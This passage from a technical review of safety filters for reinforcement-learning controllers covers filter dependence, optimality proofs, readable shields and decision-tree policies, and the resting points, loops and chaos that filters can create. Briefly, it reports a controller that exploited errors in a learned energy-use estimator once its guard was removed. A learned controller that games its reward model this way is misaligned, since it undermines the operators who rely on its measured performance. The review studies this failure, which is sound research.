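After filtering, the hand-written rules and the quantum circuit with a correction limit look almost equally safe, at 0.302 and 0.305. Before filtering, the rules' violations were 17 times as large as the circuit's. Anyone who measured only the executed actions would have missed this difference.

But the hand-written rules aren't a learned controller. All six learned controllers had small violations before filtering and larger ones afterwards, so by this measure the layers made their actions worse. The table shows that the two measurements can disagree in either direction, but it includes no learned controller whose unsafe proposals the layers made safe.

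Some violations remain after filtering because Wang's barrier filter is softened. It can violate its own condition, with a penalty, so that it always has an action to output, and the guard may then change that action again. The filter therefore lacks the guarantee of a verified filter, and these results aren't evidence against verified filters. The study is also small, and its violations are a model's one-step predictions. Wang left a third building out of the main results because all the methods produced identical trajectories there under the guard's limits.

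Separating the two layers' corrections also prevents a smaller total from being mistaken for evidence that the controller has learned the comfort band. A controller can reduce the total just by staying within the guard's limits. The correction limit reduced the quantum circuit's total correction from 0.329 to 0.261, but nearly all of the reduction was in the guard's share. The barrier filter's share, which the limit targeted, fell only from 0.140 to 0.138. The benefit was much clearer with the guard off, when the limit reduced the barrier filter's correction by 0.184 and the violation before filtering by 0.333. Wang attributes the improvement to the policy, but the barrier filter was still on, so this was not a complete filter-off test.

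The study's best example of the guard masking what a learned controller would do involved energy use rather than the comfort rule. The large network with a correction limit used about 586 kWh with the guard on and 2.6 million kWh with it off. In training, it was rewarded when another learned model estimated that energy use would be low, and without the guard it chose combinations of settings for which those estimates were badly wrong.

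### Switching the filter off for 880 agents

An earlier study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022), did run complete filter-off tests, and on a much larger scale. The researchers trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations that varied the task, the type of filter, the learning algorithm and how training accounted for the filter's corrections. They tested every trained agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. They call an agent dependent if its reward and success rate drop significantly without the filter.

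One task was to keep a pendulum upright. In the others, a spacecraft had to dock with another in two or three dimensions. It started 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres. Arriving faster than 0.2 metres per second counted as a crash. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft approached.

The results below are for a filter that simulates a backup manoeuvre and for proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that learns from the actions of its current policy.

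| Task and training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, filter, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |
| 2D docking, no filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% |
| 2D docking, no filter, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% |
| 3D docking, filter, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, filter, penalty for interventions | 89% | 92% |

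The pendulum agents succeeded every time with or without the filter, whether or not training had penalized interventions. So Hamilton and colleagues answer "Sometimes" to the question of whether agents learn to depend on the filter. Dependence varied with the task and the penalty. Even within one configuration, where the ten agents differed only in their random seed, some became dependent and others didn't.

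Dependence also varied with the type of filter. Training with a barrier filter and no penalty produced a larger drop in 2D docking, from 96 per cent to 23 per cent with one version and to 19 per cent with another. Hamilton and colleagues think switching filters interfere less with learning because they don't intervene until the last moment, while barrier filters correct the agent more often. Agents in the pendulum task sometimes depended on the filter too. When training recorded the filter's corrected action in place of the agent's own, PPO agents kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the filter but for only 65 on average without it.

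Hamilton and colleagues found that SAC agents came to depend on the filter less often than PPO agents did. But the SAC agents rarely docked even with the filter on, so removing it could not lower their success rate much.

Agents can do worse without a filter even if they never learned to rely on it. In 2D docking, agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty succeeded 73 per cent of the time with the filter and 27 per cent without it. They had never met the filter in training, so they can't have learned to rely on it. It slowed them down enough to dock. Agents trained with the filter did slightly better than these agents when both were tested without it, succeeding 34 per cent of the time. The gap between the two tests therefore measures how much the filter contributes to success, and doesn't by itself show that training with the filter caused the weakness. In this task, the lack of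 a penalty for speeding explains much of the weakness, since agents trained with a penalty but no filter did equally well in both tests.

An agent's success rate can also hide its dependence on the filter. 2D agents that had trained without a penalty docked 85 per cent of the time with a filter whose safe set was computed in advance and 83 per cent of the time without it, so by that measure they did not depend on it. But without the filter they broke a speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode. A test with the filter off therefore has to count rule violations as well as completed tasks.

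### The case for keeping the filter on

The strict separation between the controller's job and the filter's has a theorem behind it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent trains in a world where no action can have unsafe effects, and operators then run the policy with the same filter. Oh and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026. It answers the complaint that filters hold back learning by proving that a sufficiently permissive filter costs no performance in the limit. The theorem requires that:

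- the filter is perfect, meaning that it replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged, where a safe action is one that is certain to keep the machine in the largest possible safe set;
- every training episode starts inside that set;
- the machine's dynamics, the rewards and the filter stay the same over time, and the rewards are bounded;
- the policy runs through the same filter after training.

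Under these conditions, the machine never leaves the safe set during training, and algorithms known to converge on ordinary problems of this kind also converge with the filter in place. If the resulting policy earns a reward within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, the composed controller earns a reward within ε of the best policy that never breaks the rule.

The proof compares two equations. Let V(s) be the highest discounted reward obtainable from state s, and let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a. In the filtered environment,

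V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over what might happen next. Without a filter, the best safe policy satisfies the same equation, except that the maximum is only over safe actions. But a perfect filter can output every safe action and no others, so both maxima are over the same set of executed actions. The two equations are therefore the same, and because γ is less than 1 they have only one bounded solution.

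The cart's once-a-second filter is perfect in this sense, because u ≤ 10 − x allows exactly the velocities that don't take the cart past the wall. A filter that allowed only half that limit would be just as safe, but a cart at x = 6 would need two seconds instead of one to reach a loading bay at x = 9, however well its controller was trained.

The theorem is compatible with the masking argument. It guarantees the performance of the composed controller but does not constrain what the policy proposes before filtering. At x = 8, a policy that proposes 50 and one that proposes 2 execute the same action and earn the same reward, so they are equally good under the theorem.

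The same reasoning also implies that designers can use a perfect filter without making the agent dependent on it. They can subtract a penalty from the reward for every intervention. The agent can avoid the penalty by proposing safe actions itself, because the filter passes them unchanged. The highest obtainable reward stays the same, but the policies that reach it no longer depend on the filter. This holds only in the limit of perfect training. Actual training can fall well short of that, as it did for Hamilton and colleagues' 2D agents, whose success fell from 73 to 46 per cent despite a penalty.

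Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls. In another, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a walled square. A perfect filter was too hard to compute, so they trained neural networks to approximate one and built two filters from them. One relied on a network's estimate of whether the car was safe. The other simulated the car's future to check that it could still come to a stop.

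Over five random seeds, the simulating filter allowed no violations in either task. The filter that relied on the estimate allowed some, but fewer than occurred with two methods that trained without a filter. With either filter, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods, and on the circle the simulating filter did significantly better. These results agree with the theorem, although the approximate filters didn't fully meet its conditions. Oh and colleagues didn't report a test with the filter off, which would have been irrelevant for a policy meant to run with its filter.

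*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for training the controller and filter together. In its simulated game, two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Policies trained with a learned safety filter won 76.5 per cent of their games. Adding the same filter to policies trained without it raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points, leaving them far below 76.5 per cent. In a version of the game with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter cut one method's win rate from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent.

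Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, also found that a filter often makes a controller perform worse if the controller hasn't trained with it. Some designers now build the separation in from the start. *FAITH* (2026) describes a method that puts no safety term in the task reward and evaluates only the policy and the filter for deployment. In a system like this, the controller performs well partly because it has adapted to the filter.

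### When dependence is a defect

A controller's dependence on its filter is a division of labour only if the filter is always on, stays the same as in training and has its own safety case. Similarly, a car's engine isn't considered faulty for being unable to stop the car. Under these conditions, poor results with the filter off aren't a reason to reject the composed controller, because operators have ruled out running it that way.

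A controller's dependence on its filter becomes a defect when engineers plan to remove the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues had a practical reason to remove it. A joint filter for twenty robots took 16.9 milliseconds of every 50-millisecond control step and needed every robot's state and proposed action, while the learned policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot. If engineers plan to run without the filter, a collision rate of 98.3 per cent is unacceptable, and they have to train the controller to run alone, as *CBF-RL* (2025) does for a humanoid robot.

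A change to the filter is less serious for safety, because if engineers verify the new version, its proof also covers the old controller. But Oh and colleagues' performance guarantee assumes that the filter stays the same, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a controller can perform poorly with a filter it hasn't trained with. Engineers can keep the old safety case for the controller's limits only if the new filter supports it, and they need to retest whether the machine still does its job.

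The filter may also fail. Suppose the cart's filter misses a single check at x = 8. A base controller that proposes 2 stops at the wall, while one that proposes 5 goes through it, even though the two looked the same on every earlier run. The importance of this difference depends on how often the filter fails. If Gadipudi and colleagues' robots lost their filter for one whole episode in every 1,000, independently of how dangerous the episode was, the SAC policy would collide in about 98 of every 100,000 episodes, and the policy that learned only from executed actions would collide in about 8. Depending on the filter may be reasonable if even the higher rate is acceptable. Otherwise, the controller has to provide some protection of its own, and engineers need to test it with the filter off to find out whether it does.

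Even where dependence is harmless, the filtered machine's clean record is not evidence that the controller is safe. An operator may relax the filter because the machine has gone a year without a violation, even though the controller may have proposed violations all year. Records of raw proposals and interventions can help check this, though they also have limits.

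## The view that the filter and the controller must be readable

The first two views treat the filter as the part an outsider can check, but an outsider can accept a proof without following the decisions it covers. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that engineers usually store a shield as a large lookup table, which gives no reason for allowing or forbidding an action. One of their shields, for a simulated car on a three-lane highway, has 232,216 entries. A passenger who asks why the car braked can learn from the table only that the shield forbade the other actions.

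Rieder and colleagues consider a shield almost as hard to understand as the network it supervises, and think the two together make a machine difficult to predict or trust. The third view starts from this complaint. It holds that people need to follow the reasons for a decision to foresee the next one or argue that it was wrong. The parts must therefore be readable, meaning that a person can work through them and see why an input leads to an output. The weaker version of this view requires only a readable filter, while the stronger version also requires a readable base controller, which would mean replacing the neural network with something like a short program.

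### Explaining a shield with three kinds of tree

Rieder and colleagues explain shields mainly with decision trees. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the current state. The reader starts at the top and follows the answers to a leaf, which holds the result. The questions and leaves are called nodes.

The method needs only what a shield already needs, a safety rule and a model that gives the probability of each next state. From these, software computes two kinds of risk. The risk of a state s over h steps is the chance of breaking the rule within those steps if the machine acts as safely as it can. The risk of taking action a in that state is

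risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Suppose an action leads to a harmless state nine times in ten, and otherwise to a state with a risk of 50 per cent. Its risk is then 5 per cent.

The user sets a threshold, and an action counts as safe if its risk does not exceed it. Every state then falls into one of four classes:

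- safe, if every action is safe;
- critical, if some actions are safe and others are not;
- dangerous, if nothing has gone wrong yet but every action exceeds the threshold;
- unsafe, if the machine has already broken the rule.

The shield allows all safe actions. In a dangerous state, it allows only the lowest-risk action. With a threshold of zero and no step limit, the safe and critical states together make up the safe set.

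In the main example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. An operator asks why the car is not allowed to keep its speed. The Level 1 tree, which sorts states into the four classes, classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. A Level 2 tree covers only the states in this leaf and gives the allowed actions. Below 5 metres the car may only brake, while at a greater distance it could also have kept its speed.

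The Level 3 tree shows what would happen if the car kept its speed anyway. It would move to position 5 and then hit the obstacle within two steps, even if it braked from there. To build this tree, the software assumes that the machine takes the forbidden action once and the safest available action from then on. It then collects the most likely sequences of events that end in a violation until their total probability passes the threshold. In a test on a slippery frozen lake with holes, the threshold was 7.5 per cent, and the tree for one forbidden move listed sequences with a total probability of 8 per cent.

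### How small the trees are

Rieder and colleagues tested the method on frozen lakes of up to 50 by 50 squares, four highway tasks, and two versions of a task in which an aircraft must stay near the centre line while taxiing. The highway and taxiing results were:

| Task | Entries in the shield | Nodes in one tree for the whole shield | Nodes in the Level 1 tree | Average nodes in a Level 2 tree |
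|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, version 1 | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, version 2 | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree. On the three-lane highway with variable speed, a single tree replaces 232,216 entries with 555 nodes. Splitting the tree into levels reduces the size further in that case, but saves almost nothing when the speed is fixed.

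The trees are small partly because people supplied good questions for them to branch on. For the highway, these included how much distance would remain if the car accelerated. The largest Level 1 tree is large because of a few special cases in which the car can escape by changing lanes. Rieder and colleagues say that another handwritten question would shrink it drastically, but that writing one takes more knowledge of the task. Crowded environments are also harder to explain. The trees stayed small on lakes where holes covered about 4 per cent of the squares, but grew with the size of the lake where holes covered 20 per cent.

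Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes and leave a user study to future work. Their results show that the explanations are short, but not that they would help an operator predict the car's behavior or that an operator would understand them.

### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

The best-known argument for readable models comes from outside control engineering. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes mainly about bail, parole and medicine, and argues that people should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards.

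Part of the argument is that an explanation of a black box may not be faithful to it. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but one that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader can't tell which. Even a model that predicts the black box well may use different information. For example, the news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

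This objection doesn't apply to the Level 1 trees for shields. A shield has finitely many states, and the software keeps adding questions until the tree classifies every state correctly. The tree therefore gives the same classification as the shield. The objection applies fully to a tree that approximates a neural network while the network still controls the machine.

Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate. This can happen because finite data often allow many different models to perform almost equally well, and if that group is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. For some high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests banning the use of a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder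 rule would make companies report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

Philosophers have mostly answered the point about faithfulness. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) compares explanation models to the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they didn't interact. The law is false, but people who learn it understand gases better. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli) argues that an explanation doesn't have to reproduce a system's inner logic to help people judge whether a decision was justified.

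*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. An observer of a controller needs a similar ability. But the paper also describes studies in which empty explanations produced as much trust as real ones, and in which explanations made people defer to the machine more.

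These replies are persuasive about ordinary cases, but less persuasive about a controller near the edge of its safe set, where one wrong prediction can matter more than thousands of correct ones. Physicists know the conditions under which the ideal gas law fails, but an engineer with a simplified model of a neural network may not know when the model fails to match the network.

The reply about accuracy is mathematical. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat readability as a restriction on which models a learning program may choose. They split a learned model's error into two parts:

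error = error of the best model in the permitted set + extra error from failing to find that model.

Restricting the set to readable models cannot reduce the error of the best model in the set, because the larger set also contains that model. It can reduce the error that comes from choosing a model with limited data, because a program with fewer models to choose from is less likely to overfit. Readability reduces accuracy only when the first error rises by more than the second falls, so published reports that seem to conflict can all be true.

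The result concerns classification, but it suggests that Rudin's optimism may not apply to controllers. Her argument relies on finite data, and in an interview with AIhub she again gave noise in the data as the reason a simpler model is often good enough. Engineers who train a controller in a simulator can generate far more data, which puts a large network at less of a disadvantage. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, is more cautious about controllers. It reports no general method for producing readable policies that perform as well as deep reinforcement learning, and leaves open when such policies exist.

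### Training a tree to imitate a network

One way to get a readable controller is to train a neural network first and then train a decision tree to copy it. If the tree then replaces the network, its questions are the actual reasons for each action, and the objection about unfaithful explanations no longer applies. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an influential method called VIPER, which works as follows:

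1. Run the network and record each state together with the action the network chose.
2. Train a tree to predict the action from the state.
3. Run the tree, and ask the network what it would have done in each state the tree reached.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

The third step is necessary because the tree's mistakes lead it into states that the network never visited. VIPER also gives more weight to states where the worst possible action would lose more reward, by the network's estimate. For the cart, the worst action at x = 2 may waste a little time, while at x = 9 it means hitting the wall. More of the tree's questions are therefore about positions near the wall. In the video game Pong, the smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes with this weighting and 7,967 without it.

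Bastani and colleagues report these results:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. A tree with a single question was enough to balance the pole, and anyone can read a tree that small. The half-cheetah tree kept about 96 per cent of the network's score, but its 9,757 nodes are too many for anyone to follow. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted controllers that software could verify, and software can verify much larger trees than a person can read.

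Their simplified Pong controller shows how reading and proof can work together. A verification program found that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The researchers examined the case, found a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and corrected it by adding a question at the top of the tree. The program then proved that the corrected controller never loses. The original network did not fail in this case, so copying it into a tree seems to have introduced the fault, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the network had other faults.

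Trees are also only as readable as their inputs. The Atari tree received seven numbers, including the ball's position and velocity, rather than the screen image. A robot that works from camera images needs something to turn them into such numbers, and if that is a neural network, part of the controller remains opaque.

### What readable controllers cost

Researchers have tried many other readable forms. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists state machines, sets of logical clauses, mathematical expressions and small programs. A program can serve as either the filter or the controller. *MoËT* (2019) describes one earlier method that builds a program to shield the original network, and another that builds a program to replace it. The 2021 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that one programming-language approach worked in environments not used in training,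 but performed slightly worse than the networks it was based on.

Recent results with trees vary widely between tasks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) describes trees with 3 to 31 questions. With enough questions, the trees earned rewards close to the original network's in a 14-day test. *ReShap* (2026) reports that trees reached 98.9 and 102.7 per cent of two networks' scores in the game Ms. Pac-Man, but only 81.8, 55.0 and 45.6 per cent of three networks' scores in a simulated moon landing. For the network where the tree reached 81.8 per cent, logistic regression, another simple kind of model, reached 99.1 per cent, so some of the loss came from the choice of a tree.

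Trees also change how a machine moves. If each leaf holds one fixed action, a tree with ten leaves can apply at most ten different forces. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), the network balances a pole on a cart with smoothly varying forces, while the tree switches between fixed ones and lets the pole swing within a small range. But the tree's depth limits how many questions an auditor has to trace for any decision. A deeper tree can control the cart more finely but gives the auditor more to read.

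There is little evidence that people can use these controllers. The 2025 survey *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* mentions a user study in which participants found trees more interpretable than a neural network, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cites earlier studies with similar findings. But the heat pump study assumes that fewer nodes make a tree easier to read. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of real policy problems that found interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

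### What a readable filter leaves unexplained

A readable filter shows which actions it forbade and why, but not why the controller chose one allowed action over another. Suppose the cart is at x = 8, its filter acts once a second, and there is a loading bay at x = 9. If the controller proposes a velocity of 5, the filter rejects it and gives the reason that the cart would pass the wall. If the controller instead proposes −5, which takes the cart away from the bay, the filter allows it and gives no explanation. In states that Rieder and colleagues class as safe, the shield allows every action, so there is no Level 2 tree. They acknowledge that their method explains only the safety side of the machine, and that a neural network still makes the decisions.

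The filter fully explains an action when it rules out every alternative. In the braking example, the car braked because every other action was too risky, and the network's output made no difference. A readable filter therefore explains more of a machine's behaviour the more often it leaves the controller only one action.

Questions of responsibility usually need more than this. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) treats shields and accountability as separate problems. For accountability, it proposes a way to analyse whether an agent's behaviour was intentional after an autonomous system has caused harm.

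A readable filter can still help people challenge the safety rule and the model behind it. In one of the three-lane highway tasks, a few crashes happened during training despite the shield, because the model of the environment was not fully accurate. Trees built from that model would contain the same mistaken limits, with clear reasons for them. But an expert who reads that a car may keep its speed at a distance of 6 metres can object that this is too close, and would be much less likely to notice the problem in a table with 232,216 entries.

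Like the filter's proof, the explanation remains valid when engineers retrain the controller. If the controller itself must be readable, someone has to read each new version. Rudin notes that small changes in training data can produce a completely different decision tree, and welcomes this because experts can then choose the tree they find clearest. But it makes more work for an auditor who has to compare successive versions.

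A readable controller doesn't make a machine's behaviour obvious either. The cart's first controller, u = 12 − x, is easy to read, but the formula alone doesn't show that the controller drives the cart into the wall. An auditor still needs a model of the machine, and either a simulation or a proof.

For simple tasks, requiring the controller to be readable as well as the filter may make the filter unnecessary. The corrected Pong tree had its own proof, so it needed no filter. Filters are most useful for machines whose controllers are too complex for such a proof, and a tree that copies one of these controllers may be no easier to read than the tables that Rieder and colleagues wanted to replace.

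## How much behaviour a safety guarantee leaves open

A guaranteed limit is enough for someone who only worries about the cart hitting the wall, but someone waiting at the loading bay needs to know when the cart will arrive.

Three different controllers for a cart that starts at x = 5 can satisfy the same safety guarantee. The first, u = 9 − x, takes the cart to the loading bay at x = 9 and stops it there. The second moves it back and forth between x = 2 and x = 8 at 1 metre per second forever. The third never moves it. Every action they propose is within the barrier filter's limit, so the guarantee holds for all three without the filter intervening, but only the first controller does the required job.

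The guarantee doesn't restrict individual actions much either. If the motor can drive the cart at up to 5 metres per second in either direction, the filter rules out only three-tenths of that range at x = 8, and none of it between x = 0 and x = 5.

A controller that reaches its goal on its own may not reach it once a safety filter is on. This limits one defence of relying on a verified filter, in which engineers first establish that the base controller reaches its goal and then add a filter that works with any controller.

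### What filtering preserves

A run in which the filter never intervenes is the same as it would have been without the filter. So if a controller settles at a target well inside the safe set, it will still settle there from starting points close enough to the target, because the filter does not intervene in those runs.

Engineers can sometimes extend this to every starting point in the safe set. Suppose the controller always reduces V, a measure of how far the machine is from its target that engineers call a Lyapunov function. If the safe set consists of all states where V is at most some number c, the controller never takes the machine out of it. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the filter then never acts and the machine always reaches its target. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems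 (Extended)* (2026) instead derives a base controller that keeps the filter idle.

Both methods require a proof that V falls under the controller, and engineers seldom have one for a large neural network. Without one, the filter will sometimes intervene, and the controller may then no longer act smoothly, reach its goal, remain stable, or even keep the machine's state within any bound.

### Rapid switching at the boundary

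Smoothness is the easiest of these losses to see. Predictive filters can chatter near a limit, as switching filters do. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig measured this on a small drone in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023). The base controller tried to follow a path that swung 1.5 metres to either side, while a predictive filter kept the drone within 0.75 metres. Near the limits, the drone's oscillations averaged 16.3 centimetres from peak to peak.

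Chattering happens because the standard predictive filter minimizes only its next correction, so it lets the machine come very close to the limit and then has to correct it sharply. Chattering can also weaken the safety guarantee. The proof assumes a bound on the error in the filter's model of the machine, and that bound may not hold for commands that change faster than any used to build the model.

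The proposed remedy is to minimize the corrections over the next M steps together:

Σ w(j) ‖π(x_j) − u_j‖², summed from j = 0 to M − 1.

Here x_j is the state the filter predicts j steps ahead, π(x_j) is the action the base controller would output in that state, u_j is the action the filter plans, and w(j) is a weight that can shrink for later steps. Setting M = 1 gives the standard filter. With M = 10, the drone's oscillation fell to 3.6 centimetres and the largest correction fell by about a third.

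The filter that produced smoother motion intervened more often because it started to act earlier. It corrected the drone at about 194 of 497 steps, compared with 76 for the standard version. It also has to run the base controller on predicted states, which is possible with a neural network, even one that nobody can interpret, but not with a human pilot. An alternative that penalized every change of command corrected the drone at about 299 steps, and in simulation it altered commands that were already safe.

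Other designs change the filter's formula. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) replaces the switch between "pass" and "correct" with a single smooth expression. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives designers a parameter for trading early, gentle corrections against late, aggressive ones. Smooth motion does not guarantee that the machine will reach its destination.

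### How a filter can stop a machine short of its goal

Mestres and colleagues study base controllers that, without a filter, bring the machine to its target from every starting point. They show that adding a barrier filter can create new resting points, where the machine stops without reaching the target.

Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where g describes how the action affects the state. Let F(x) be the rate of change under the base controller alone. A state x* at which the unfiltered machine would keep moving becomes a resting point exactly when

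h(x*) = 0 and F(x*) = δ g(x*) G(x*)⁻¹ g(x*)ᵀ ∇h(x*) for some δ < 0.

The first part means that x* lies on the boundary of the safe set. In the second, ∇h points into the safe set, in the direction in which h rises fastest, and G holds the weights that the filter uses to measure the size of a correction. If the controller can set the velocity directly in every direction and the weights are equal, the second part becomes F(x*) = δ∇h(x*). Since δ is negative, the base controller is pushing straight out of the safe set. The filter cancels that push, leaving no sideways motion to carry the machine along the boundary.

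Take a point in the plane whose controller sets its velocity to u = −x, so that it heads straight for the origin. A disc of radius 1, centred at (3, 0), is in the way. The safe set is everything outside the disc, and

h(x) = (x₁ − 3)² + x₂² − 1.

At (4, 0), on the far side of the disc from the origin, the controller proposes (−4, 0) and ∇h is (2, 0). The condition holds with δ = −2, so the point stops there. At (2, 0), on the near side, the controller proposes (−2, 0) and ∇h is also (−2, 0). The condition would need δ = 1, which is positive, so (2, 0) is not a resting point. The proposal already moves the point away from the disc, so the filter does not change it. Everywhere else on the circle, the proposal has a component along the circle, so (4, 0) is the only new resting point.

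It's also unstable. Let θ be the angle around the disc's centre, measured from (4, 0). On the boundary the filtered motion follows

dθ/dt = 3 sin θ,

so a small offset grows about twentyfold each second. A point that starts on the boundary at θ = 0.01 radians slides round the disc and leaves it for the origin after about 1.9 seconds. If the offset is a millionth of a radian, this takes about 5 seconds. Only points that start exactly on the line behind the disc get stuck, and on a real machine a little noise would soon dislodge them.

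No continuous controller can steer a system round an obstacle such as a disc from every starting point. Some starting points lead round it one way and some the other, and those in between do neither. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes a single unstable resting point as the best one can expect in such cases.

### Resting points that attract nearby motion

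The worse cases are those in which the machine gets stuck from a whole region of starting points. In one example from Mestres and colleagues, the controller again sets a point's velocity directly, and the safe set is the inside of a disc with no obstacle in it. The disc is centred at (0, 2) and has a radius of about 3.16. The controller is

u = (−5x₁ + 8x₂, −2x₁ + 3x₂).

Without the filter, this controller always reaches the origin, though it sometimes leaves the disc on the way. At (3, 3), on the boundary, it proposes the vector (9, 3), which points directly away from the disc's centre. The filter stops the point there, and nearby points drift to (3, 3) and stay.

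The controller u = −x never has this problem in the same disc, because its straight path to the origin stays inside. Both controllers reach the origin without the filter and satisfy the same guarantee with it, but with the filter only u = −x is sure to reach the origin.

Adjusting the filter's α changes neither where these points are nor whether they attract. A linear controller's eigenvalues, its usual summary, describe how fast the unfiltered motion dies away, but they don't determine whether the filtered system has an attracting resting point. For a disc-shaped obstacle and a machine that can move in every direction, Mestres and colleagues prove that, for any two negative eigenvalues, one controller with those eigenvalues creates an attracting resting point and another creates only a single unstable one.

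The obstacle's shape also matters, since a peanut-shaped one can trap a point in the dent on its far side. For one machine with fewer actuators than state variables, the researchers found an obstacle that creates an attracting resting point under every linear controller that would otherwise reach the target. They don't rule out a nonlinear controller that avoids this resting point.

Designers can search for a better controller when one exists. Chen and colleagues do this by adjusting the base controller, α and the filter's weights together, using simulated runs of the filtered machine. In their obstacle-avoidance examples, this removed attracting resting points while keeping the machine safe. The method applies to linear machines with linear controllers, and designers lose the convenience of designing the controller and the filter separately.

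### Drift, loops and chaos inside the limits

A filtered machine can also keep moving and never reach its target state. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car whose filter limits sideslip, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels, to 2 degrees on one side. The model's two state variables are sideslip and yaw rate, which is how fast the car is turning. The base controller keeps the steering straight, and without the filter the car returns to straight driving at any speed.

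While the filter corrects the steering, it sets the rate at which the car approaches the limit. The rest of the motion, along the limit, grows or shrinks at a rate z that neither α nor the base controller can change. At 10 metres per second, z is −11.9 per second, and the car always recovers. Above 12.9 metres per second z is positive, reaching 43.8 per second at 30 metres per second. At that speed, a car that starts with no sideslip recovers only if its initial yaw rate is between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range, the filter keeps the sideslip within 2 degrees by steering harder and harder, while the yaw rate grows without bound. The linear model leaves out the steering and tyre limits that a real car would reach first.

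Loops are also possible. Designers can prevent them in two dimensions by making α steep enough, but this may not work in three. Mestres and colleagues describe a point that starts on a circle on the surface of a spherical obstacle and travels round that circle forever, whatever α the designer chooses. In a system with three state variables and only one resting point, the target, Kiss and colleagues found a loop that attracted every solution they computed from outside a narrow region around the target.

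They also found a chaotic filtered system that repeatedly touched its limit but never crossed it. In chaotic motion, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, and here they grew about a thousandfold every 80 units of time. The controller was a short linear formula that anyone could read. An observer with the full equations of both the controller and the filter could be certain that the system would stay within its limit, but could not predict where it would be much later. The base controller was unstable even without the filter, and a stable unfiltered system cannot become chaotic in this way.

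### What queries can find

An auditor can check for new resting points without reading the controller. The condition for one depends on the model of the machine, the safe set, the filter's weights and the controller's output at points on the boundary. The first three are in the filter's documents, and the auditor can get the fourth by feeding the network boundary states and recording its proposals.

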